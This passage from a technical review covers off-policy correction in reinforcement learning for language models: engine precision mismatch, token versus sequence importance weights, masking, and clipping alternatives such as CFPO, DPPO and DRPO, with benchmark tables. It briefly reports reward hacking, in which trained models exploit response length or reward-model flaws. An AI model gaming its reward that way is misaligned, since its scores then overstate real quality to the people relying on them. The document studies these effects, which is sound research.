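A response of 1,000 tokens has almost 500,000 pairs of tokens, so the terms the approximation drops can add up even when each one is tiny.

Zheng and colleagues then split each token's ratio into two factors. With π_old for the policy that generated the batch, as the training engine computes it, and μ_old for the same weights in the inference engine,

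ρ_t = ( π_old / μ_old ) · ( π / π_old )

The first factor is the mismatch between the engines, and the second is the staleness of the samples. The approximation is accurate only if both stay close to 1.

They conclude that leaving out the weights invalidates the approximation. The algebra alone does not quite show this, because the unweighted gradient is also correct when π equals μ and only slightly wrong when the two are close. A stronger reason to keep the weights is that they cancel drift that would otherwise build up over many updates.

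### The Qwen team's experiments

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested these ideas on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0 and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Each update used 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, with the mean reward of the responses to each prompt as the baseline. They deliberately made the mismatch large by using 8-bit numbers in the inference engine and 16-bit numbers in the training engine. They capped the importance weights at 5.

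They also tested routing replay, in which the training engine reuses recorded expert choices. One version, R2, replays the experts that the training engine chose for the old policy, so the experts stay the same across several updates on one batch. The other, R3, replays the inference engine's choices, so the two engines also use the same experts. Both versions introduce bias because training improves a policy with fixed experts, while the finished model chooses its own.

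With one update per batch, REINFORCE with importance weights was stable and had the best scores. Without the weights, training quickly collapsed and entropy fell sharply. Dividing each response's gradient by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores. Adding R3 brought the two engines' probabilities closer together but did not improve the scores, and training with R3 but without the weights still collapsed.

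Zheng and colleagues attribute that last failure to the bias that routing replay introduces. However, R3 only makes the engines use the same experts, and they still differ in precision. When VeXact removed the whole mismatch, REINFORCE stayed stable without importance weights. Reducing the mismatch only partly may therefore not be enough when nothing corrects the rest.

When Zheng and colleagues reused each batch for several updates, the weights alone no longer kept training stable. With two or four updates per batch, runs without clipping or without routing replay collapsed early. R2 did better than R3 with two updates, but with four or eight it could not keep training stable and R3 did better. A plausible reason is that R2 leaves the first update on each batch unbiased, which matters less as the number of updates grows. They do not report repeated runs with different seeds, so the ranking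 of R2 and R3 is less certain than the need for clipping and some form of replay.

### One weight per token or one per response

Weighting every token by the ratio of the whole response would remove the approximation. In Li and Liu's (2025) analysis, these full sequence weights have no bias, but their variance can grow exponentially with the response length T, whereas token-level weights have a bias that can grow with the square of T.

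The bias arises because token-level weights ignore how likely each policy is to produce the text before a token. Suppose the two policies' next-token distributions differ by at most ε. By token t, their distributions over the preceding text can differ by up to (t − 1) · ε. The choice of token t contributes another factor of ε, and summing (t − 1) · ε² over a response of T tokens gives about ε²T²/2.

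A related result in the paper on trust region masking bounds the error in the estimated change in reward by T(T − 1) · D, where T is the number of tokens and D is the largest KL divergence at any token. With 4,096 tokens and D = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, but the best still gives 4.1 in their example, about four times the largest possible reward. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual error may be far smaller.

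To see where the variance comes from, suppose the ratios of different tokens are independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of v. The average squared weight of a response is then

E[ρ(y)²] = (1 + v)^T

If token ratios are typically off by 1 percent, v is 0.0001. The average squared weight is then 1.1 for a response of 1,000 tokens, 2.7 for 10,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 100,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, a handful of responses with huge weights would determine the whole update.

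Li and Liu consider the bias of token-level weights tolerable when the policies differ only because of recent updates, since clipping can limit that difference. They expect more collapses when the sampling and training engines also contribute to the difference, because clipping limits only how far training changes the policy.

### Truncation and masking

Most practical methods accept some bias to avoid extreme weights. Some cap the weights: the Qwen team capped them at 5, and TOPR caps them only for bad responses. Others use masking, which drops a token or a whole response if its ratio is too far from 1.

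Yu and colleagues compared these options by training mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics problems, with three random seeds each. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two of the models.

| Correction | Smaller Qwen model | 30-billion-parameter Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 68.7% |
| Capped token ratio | 31.4% | 69.1% |
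| Masked tokens | 34.2% | 69.0% |
| Capped response ratio | 32.3% | 69.0% |
| Masked responses | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Confidence-dependent cap | 34.8% | 69.9% |

The uncorrected runs ended slightly above the untrained models, which scored 28.9 and 67.8 percent, so the mismatch did not ruin training as it did in the Qwen team's experiments. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, and neither token-level nor response-level correction is consistently better than the other.

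The confidence-dependent cap is Yu and colleagues' own method. They measure the disagreement between engines as a difference in log-odds, d. If the training engine gives a token probability p, its importance ratio is

ρ = p + (1 − p) · e^d

At d = 1, the ratio is 1.86 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens. Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p). With λ = 2.3, the caps for these two tokens are 2.15 and 1.02.

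A cap can also be too low. On the smaller model, a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced accuracy to 8.9 percent, far below that of the untrained model. It may have done this because a low cap turns random errors in the inference engine's probabilities into a consistent bias. Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9, the inference engine gives it 0.91 or 0.89 equally often, and every response earns a reward of 1. The errors cancel without weights, but with weights capped at 1, the average gradient on the log-odds of A is 0.004, so training keeps raising the probability of the more likely token.

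Very small weights add little variance. In one trained model, weights above 1 accounted for 99.96 percent of it. When Yu and colleagues also raised the smallest weights, accuracy fell to 6.0 percent.

Li and colleagues argue for masking whole responses rather than single tokens, because one token with a large mismatch makes the rest of the response unreliable. *Diagnosing* capped token weights and also removed responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this combination nearly matched the reward of the VeXact run, although the project needed VeXact as a reference to confirm that its thresholds worked.

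A rule that drops a response for any bad token penalises long responses. If one token in 10,000 violates the limit, about 90 percent of 1,000-token responses survive, compared with 37 percent of 10,000-token responses. Averaging the log-ratio over a response's tokens avoids this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed an averaging rule after four of their GRPO runs on a 14-billion-parameter model crashed, including on-policy ones, and they report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted it.

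### Damage after an unlikely prefix

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) looked for the tokens that cause a collapse. They studied staleness rather than mismatch, using each set of responses for 1,024 updates on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO's usual clip kept training stable but discarded so many tokens that accuracy levelled off early. A much looser clip, which allowed ratios from 0 to 5, improved accuracy faster at first but later led to a collapse.

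Before the collapse, the policy had made some tokens in low-scoring responses extremely unlikely. Tian and colleagues marked those whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Training still collapsed when they removed only the marked tokens from it, but not when they kept the marked tokens and removed the other tokens that came after the first marked one.

This result makes sense because a marked token's own tiny ratio already shrinks its gradient. Suppose the next token has a ratio of 0.9. Token-level weighting gives it a weight of 0.9, although the policy is now at least 10,000 times less likely to produce the marked token that leads to it. The exact correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to that point:

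ρ_{1:t} = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_t

If the other ratios are near 1, the exact weight is below 0.0001. Token-level training therefore keeps adjusting how the policy continues text it almost never writes, and these changes can spread to other text through the shared parameters.

Tian and colleagues drop any low-scoring response that contains a marked token. With this rule and the loose clip, they could train in as few as four large rounds of sampling. Average accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard GRPO on four of five models, and training took about a third less time on average.

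MinPRO, the method of Lei and colleagues that multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest earlier one, responds to the same problem. They tested other ways of summarising the prefix on an 8-billion-parameter model with samples 64 to 79 updates old:

| Prefix information in the weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6% |
| Full product of ratios | 52.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios | 54.0% |
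| Geometric mean of ratios | 57.3% |
| Smallest earlier ratio | 58.3% |

The full product of the ratios is theoretically correct before clipping, but it did worst, probably because its extreme values cause high variance or hit the clipping limit. Using the smallest ratio is less exact but avoids multiplying thousands of ratios together. Its advantage over using no prefix information was only 0.6 points when the samples were nearly fresh, so it matters mainly when the policies differ a lot.

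*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, in which divergence early in a response can tighten the limit on later tokens. The same product of ratios applies to a mismatch between the sampling and training engines, but Tian and colleagues did not repeat their masking test on a run that collapsed from that mismatch alone.

### Reducing the mismatch itself

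Higher precision is a simpler remedy than reweighting. The common 16-bit format BF16 has rounding errors about eight times larger than those of the older FP16 because it stores fewer digits. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) reports that training failed to converge at the software's default precision even on a trivial task, rewarding a small model for short answers. It cites earlier work in which FP16 eliminated the problem. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, however, the smaller model's accuracy was 31.0 percent with FP16, the same as with no correction.

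Precision may not be the only cause of the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise, so it cannot be a fixed property of the software. When average response length surged, lowering the learning rate stabilised training, reduced the mismatch and gave higher peak performance than importance weights did.

This finding is compatible with the VeXact result if each problem makes the other worse. Mismatch biases the updates, and large or noisy updates may move the policy to text on which the engines disagree more. Fixing either problem could then prevent a collapse. Runs with VeXact at several learning rates would show how much instability remains when the engines agree exactly.

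## Limits on how far one batch can move the policy

If large updates can damage the policy and widen the gap between the two engines, one safeguard is to limit how far each batch can move the policy. PPO and GRPO use clipping for this. Several methods from 2026 replace the clip with either a penalty that pulls a token's probability back after it has moved too far or a different measure of how far it has moved.

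### A penalty in place of the clip

PPO's clip stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its importance ratio ρ has moved more than ε from 1 in the direction its advantage A favours. The clip does not pull the ratio back, and the ratio can keep moving away from 1 because updates for other tokens change the same weights and Adam's momentum carries earlier gradients forward.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, use a quadratic penalty instead:

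ρ·A − |A| · (ρ−1)² / (2ε)

Their method, CFPO, takes this formula from Simple Policy Optimization, an earlier algorithm for simulated environments. (It is unrelated to Single-stream Policy Optimization, which has the same initials.) The derivative with respect to ρ is

A − |A| · (ρ−1)/ε

Since A equals sign(A) · |A|, the derivative is zero at

ρ = 1 + sign(A)·ε

The second derivative is −|A|/ε, so this point is a maximum. With ε = 0.2, it lies at a ratio of 1.2 for a token in a good response and 0.8 for one in a bad response, the same values at which PPO's clip takes effect. The size of the advantage changes the strength of the gradient but not the location of the maximum.

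The table shows the derivatives for A = 1 and ε = 0.2.

| Ratio ρ | Clipping | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 |

At ρ = 1.3, clipping gives 0 and the penalty gives −0.5, so CFPO lowers the token's probability even though the response was good. The penalty also acts inside the permitted range, halving the push at ρ = 1.1, so CFPO moves the policy less than clipping does at the same learning rate.

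The penalty sets a target for the ratio but does not limit the size of the update. For example, if a token with an advantage of −1 has become ten times as likely, the derivative of its objective with respect to the ratio is −1 under clipping and −46 under the penalty. The penalty is also proportional to |A|, so it does not discourage the policy from changing on responses with zero advantage.

### Human-feedback training with leave-one-out advantages

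Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the OpenRLHF library's default settings and two responses per prompt. They compared two methods that both used leave-one-out advantages. The baseline, which they call RLOO, kept PPO's clip. They ran each method once with a KL penalty of β = 0.0001 and once without. Each sampling batch was eight times as large as a training batch, so most updates used slightly stale samples.

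| Test | Start | RLOO | RLOO, no KL penalty | CFPO | CFPO, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 5.22 | 7.25 | 8.15 | 11.26 | 11.55 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 3.52 | 18.17 | 16.39 | 17.08 | 16.08 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 20.1 | 22.5 |
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| Average capability | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 0.572 |

IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and the last row averages six general tests. The two methods improved about equally on Arena-Hard, but CFPO lost much less on IFEval and the general tests. Removing the KL penalty lowered RLOO's average capability by 0.026 and CFPO's by only 0.005.

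The difference between the two AlpacaEval scores gives a rough idea of how much a model gains from long answers. It is 10.9 points for RLOO and 5.8 for CFPO with the KL penalty, so CFPO reduced the reliance on length without removing it. This is consistent with the training curves, where RLOO's reward rose quickly and then levelled off while responses grew longer, whereas CFPO's reward rose almost in a straight line and response length stayed stable.

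Most of RLOO's capability loss was on three tests: ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, and with the KL penalty its score on grade-school maths rose from 0.762 to 0.813. Those three tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers or sentences, so part of the drop may reflect a change in writing style rather than lost knowledge.

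Çağatan and colleagues also plot the KL divergence between consecutive policies, which stays lower and steadier under CFPO, but they do not report the total drift from the reference. CFPO may have preserved the model's abilities by keeping it closer to the reference, or it may have moved the model just as far in a less harmful direction.

None of these four runs collapsed, so they are evidence about reward hacking and side effects rather than collapse. A lower learning rate for RLOO might have had similar benefits, since CFPO takes smaller steps and the default settings were designed for the clipped loss. The similar Arena-Hard scores show that CFPO did not simply learn less, but only RLOO runs at several learning rates could determine whether a lower rate would work as well.

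### Up to 16 passes over the same samples

The reasoning experiments tested stability more directly. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO's advantages, three answers per problem and no KL penalty. They varied the number of training passes over each batch, and the table shows the percent accuracy on MATH500 with 4, 8 or 16 passes.

| Starting model | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 8 | GRPO, 16 | CFPO, 4 | CFPO, 8 | CFPO, 16 |
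|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 55.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| 3B base | 64.8 | 46.2 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B base | 72.2 | 71.0 | 0.2 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 20.6 |
| 1.5B instruction-tuned | 54.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

With 16 passes, GRPO failed on all six models. CFPO failed on two, the 1.5B and 7B base models, which scored 2.0 and 5.9 percent on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

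The smaller of the two had already fallen to 28.0 percent accuracy on GSM8K at eight passes, from 57.0 percent at four. Çağatan and colleagues attribute CFPO's weak GSM8K results to unfinished answers and answers in the wrong language, not to worse reasoning. But such answers can also be early signs of a collapse.

CFPO's extra stability did not lead to better models. Under both methods, every model in the table was less accurate after 16 passes than after four. The stability is useful mainly when a team cannot tell in advance how much reuse a model will tolerate.

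A second set of runs on the 3B base model split each batch into as many as eight smaller updates. Splitting alone did not cause a collapse, but GRPO could collapse when splitting was combined with four passes, which were safe without it. In these runs, the KL between consecutive policies was about the same under GRPO and CFPO. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that large shifts between policies do not explain the difference in stability. But KL averaged over all tokens could miss large shifts in a few of them.

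### Where neither rule helps

The clipped baseline differs from the RLOO in the 2024 experiments, which used neither a clip nor an importance ratio. The CFPO results therefore compare two ways of restraining repeated updates, and do not show that CFPO is better than unclipped RLOO or plain REINFORCE.

With one update per batch, both rules reduce to the ordinary policy gradient and do not limit the update, unless ρ also includes the numerical mismatch between the engines.

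Neither rule limits how far the policy can drift from the reference, because ρ resets to 1 with each new batch. If a token's probability can rise by 20 percent per batch, it can go from 1 percent to near certainty in 26 batches.

### Why a ratio is a poor measure of movement

The usual theory behind clipping limits the total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the next token, with sampling policy μ,

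TV = ½ · Σ_a |π(a) − μ(a)| = ½ · E_μ|ρ − 1|

PPO estimates this average from a single sample, because it checks |ρ − 1| only for the token that the sampler chose. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that estimate can be. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, far outside the usual clipping range, although less than 1 percent of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 percent of the probability, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within the range.

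Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), measures the change in probability directly. It drops a token's update when both of these hold:

- the token has moved in the direction its advantage favours, so that ρ > 1 with A > 0, or ρ < 1 with A < 0
- the divergence between μ and π at that position exceeds a threshold δ

The simplest version measures divergence as |π − μ| for the sampled token. Other versions use a KL divergence or track the 20 most likely tokens, with similar results. The table compares the probabilities a token can reach before each rule blocks further movement.

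| Probability when sampled | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0 to 0.151 |

At these settings, DPPO is stricter than PPO for tokens with a probability above 0.75 and looser for all others. It lets the probability of any token that began below 0.15 fall to zero.

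DPPO's main theoretical guarantee, like the first bound for trust region masking, is weak for long responses. At these thresholds, the error it allows far exceeds the largest possible reward, so the case for DPPO depends on experiments.

### A few updates behind the collapse

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy on them. They computed advantages by subtracting the group mean from each reward, which matches RLOO up to a constant factor, and made four updates from each batch.

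Policy gradient training with token-level importance weights, but no limit on how far the policy could move, collapsed as the gap between the training and inference engines grew. Capping the weights at 3 made training collapse sooner. DPPO kept the gap small and reached nearly perfect accuracy.

The limit worked only when Qi and colleagues measured movement from the inference engine's own probabilities. Many systems recompute these probabilities in the training engine and measure movement from the recomputed values. DPPO's KL version also collapsed when it used the recomputed values, with everything else unchanged.

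They then looked for the smallest restriction that would keep the unlimited version from collapsing. In below-average responses, they dropped tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling, and this was enough. These tokens made up no more than 0.5 percent of updates. A threshold of 0.8 only delayed the collapse, and a threshold of 0.5 measured from the recomputed probabilities also failed.

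This is strong evidence that a small group of negative updates drove the collapse. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalising a token the model considers likely corrupts what the model knows. The failure with recomputed probabilities suggests a further explanation, that many of these tokens may be ones on which the two engines disagreed sharply. If training itself had changed their probabilities, measuring from the training engine should have caught them too. If the engines did disagree, the rule partly filters out numerical mismatch.

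DPPO's rule also differs from the one Tian and colleagues used, which drops bad responses containing a token whose ratio has fallen below 0.0001. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.00005 breaks both rules, but one that falls from 0.01 to 0.0000005 breaks only Tian and colleagues' rule, so DPPO would let its probability keep falling. Tian and colleagues saw the damage when they made hundreds of updates on one batch, which Qi and colleagues did not test.

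### What DPPO gained over ratio clipping

Looser limits on rare tokens can speed up learning. When Qi and colleagues removed GRPO's clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. The model learned fastest at first when they removed only the lower limit, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell. Many of the tokens that GRPO clipped were numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often shape an argument.

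In five larger experiments on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a widened upper clip and ended with higher accuracy on competition problems. GRPO collapsed in one of the five. On the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO did better without routing replay than the ratio-based methods did with it.

DPPO also raised scores in human-feedback training, but it did not prevent reward hacking. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. After 150 steps of DPPO, the Qwen model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate had risen from 59.4 to 80.9 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for GRPO. The reward model's score rose from 51 to 70 by step 450, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval.

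### A smooth version of DPPO

DPPO has the same weakness as PPO's clip. A token just inside the threshold gets its full push, and one just outside gets none and no pull back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, apply the quadratic penalty to DPPO's measure of movement:

ρ·A − |A| · μ · (ρ−1)² / (2δ)

The only new factor is μ, the token's probability when sampled. Since μ·(ρ−1) = π − μ, the maximum now lies at

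π = μ + sign(A)·δ

which is DPPO's threshold. Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies a token's usual gradient by 1 − |π − μ|/δ when the token has moved in the direction its advantage favours, and by 1 + |π − μ|/δ when it has moved the other way.

The factor μ matters most for rare tokens. For the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, with a positive advantage, CFPO at ε = 0.2 multiplies the gradient by −494, even though the probability changed by less than 0.01. DRPO at δ = 0.15 multiplies it by 0.93. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8 percent of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less, so extreme multipliers need not be rare. Numerical mismatch can also cause them. If ρ is 3 only because the engines compute different probabilities, CFPO's multiplier for a positive advantage is −9.

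In six settings, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of any other method tested. GRPO and Simple Policy Optimization, whose loss CFPO uses, were often unstable. This was especially true with 8-bit arithmetic, where they tended to collapse before reaching a reasonable accuracy. Training with importance weights and no limit on how far the policy could move did well in some settings, but it lost accuracy during training in three of the six. On a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 25 to 17 percent.

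DRPO's advantage over a well-tuned DPPO was smaller. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, DPPO did about as well as DRPO once Yao and colleagues raised DPPO's threshold to 0.6. At 16 bits, DRPO remained ahead even when DPPO used its best threshold, 0.15. A variant of DRPO that applied the penalty only beyond DPPO's threshold performed about as well as full DRPO, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the pull back toward the threshold.

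Yao and colleagues give δ as 12.5 in these experiments, which is hard to interpret because a probability cannot change by more than 1. With that value, DRPO's multiplier would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08, and the penalty would never reverse an update. The figure may instead be the coefficient 1/(2δ), which would make δ 0.04. They used the same figure for Simple Policy Optimization (SPO). Under either reading, SPO's ε was far from the 0.2 used in the CFPO experiments, so SPO's collapses are only indirect evidence about CFPO.

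### Predicting whether an update increases the divergence

DPPO uses a divergence to measure how far the policy has moved at a token, but it still uses the ratio to predict whether the next update would move the policy further away. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this prediction can be wrong when the divergence covers several tokens.

Suppose the sampling policy gave tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, and the current policy gives them 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09. The sampler chose B in a good response. B's ratio is 1.1, so a further push seems to lead away from the sampling policy. But raising B takes probability mainly from A, which has grown far too much, and the KL divergence falls. For a sampled token k, the rate of change is

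(π_k − μ_k) + Σ_i π_i · (μ_i − π_i)

which is 0.01 − 0.21 = −0.20 here. The ratio reflects only the first term.

Zhou and colleagues drop an update only if this formula predicts that it will increase the divergence. In a test on 61 batches, about 1,435 tokens per batch were beyond the threshold, and the new rule and DPPO's rule treated only 82 of them differently. Among those tokens, the divergence later rose for 34.2 percent of the ones the new rule kept and 36.9 percent of the ones DPPO's rule kept. The new rule still improved accuracy over DPPO in all four training settings. Both methods were stable, while GRPO with a widened upper clip collapsed in the two settings with 8-bit arithmetic.

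### Classifying the limits

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, place these rules in a grid with two dimensions, the divergence that a rule limits and the way it estimates that divergence from a sampled token. Many common divergences have the form

D = Σ_a μ(a) · f(ρ(a))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For TV, f(ρ) is ½|ρ − 1|. For KL(μ ‖ π) it is −log ρ, and for the χ² divergence it is (ρ − 1)². The grid has three estimators:

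- Single-sample estimation uses f(ρ) for the sampled token, regardless of how likely the token was.
- Atomic estimation uses μ·f(ρ), the sampled token's own term in the sum.
- Binary estimation treats all the other tokens as one and adds their combined term.

PPO's clip limits a single-sample estimate of TV, and the simplest version of DPPO limits binary TV. DAPO's clip is close to a single-sample KL limit because it allows larger increases than decreases, as does a range that is symmetric in log ρ. For example, such a range that starts at 0.8 ends at 1.25.

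Cai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with each combination, using eight updates per batch and no KL penalty toward the reference. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks and then on four coding benchmarks.

| Divergence | Single-sample | Binary | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 27.7 / 52.4 (GRPO) | 39.0 / 53.8 (DPPO) | 36.3 / 54.9 |
| Hellinger | 31.8 / 54.4 | 35.4 / 55.9 | 36.9 / 58.1 |
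| χ² | 27.7 / 52.4 | 34.8 / 54.8 | 40.5 / 57.2 |
| KL | 34.6 / 54.3 | 37.2 / 55.9 | 41.5 / 59.7 |

DPPO scored 11.3 points higher than GRPO's ratio clipping in mathematics and 1.4 points higher in coding. The atomic KL limit scored 13.8 and 7.3 points higher than ratio clipping. Accounting for the token's probability helped with every divergence. No divergence was best throughout, since TV led under binary estimation in mathematics but came last under atomic estimation. TV and χ² have identical single-sample scores because both limits produce the same range of ratios, 0.8 to 1.2.

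These gains may come as much from looser limits as from better measures of how far the policy moves. Cai and colleagues set the thresholds so that the single-sample rules shared a lower bound of 0.8 on the ratio, then reused each threshold for the other two estimators without further tuning. With these thresholds, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 under GRPO's clip and to 0.30 under DPPO. It can rise to about 0.93 under the atomic KL limit, if that limit applies to the absolute value of log ρ as in the single-sample version.

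The training curves fit this explanation. Under the single-sample limits, entropy fell rapidly toward zero and scores levelled off early, while the other runs kept moderate entropy and continued to improve. GRPO's low scores here therefore reflect a loss of exploration more than a sudden collapse. Running each combination at several thresholds would separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of a wider range.
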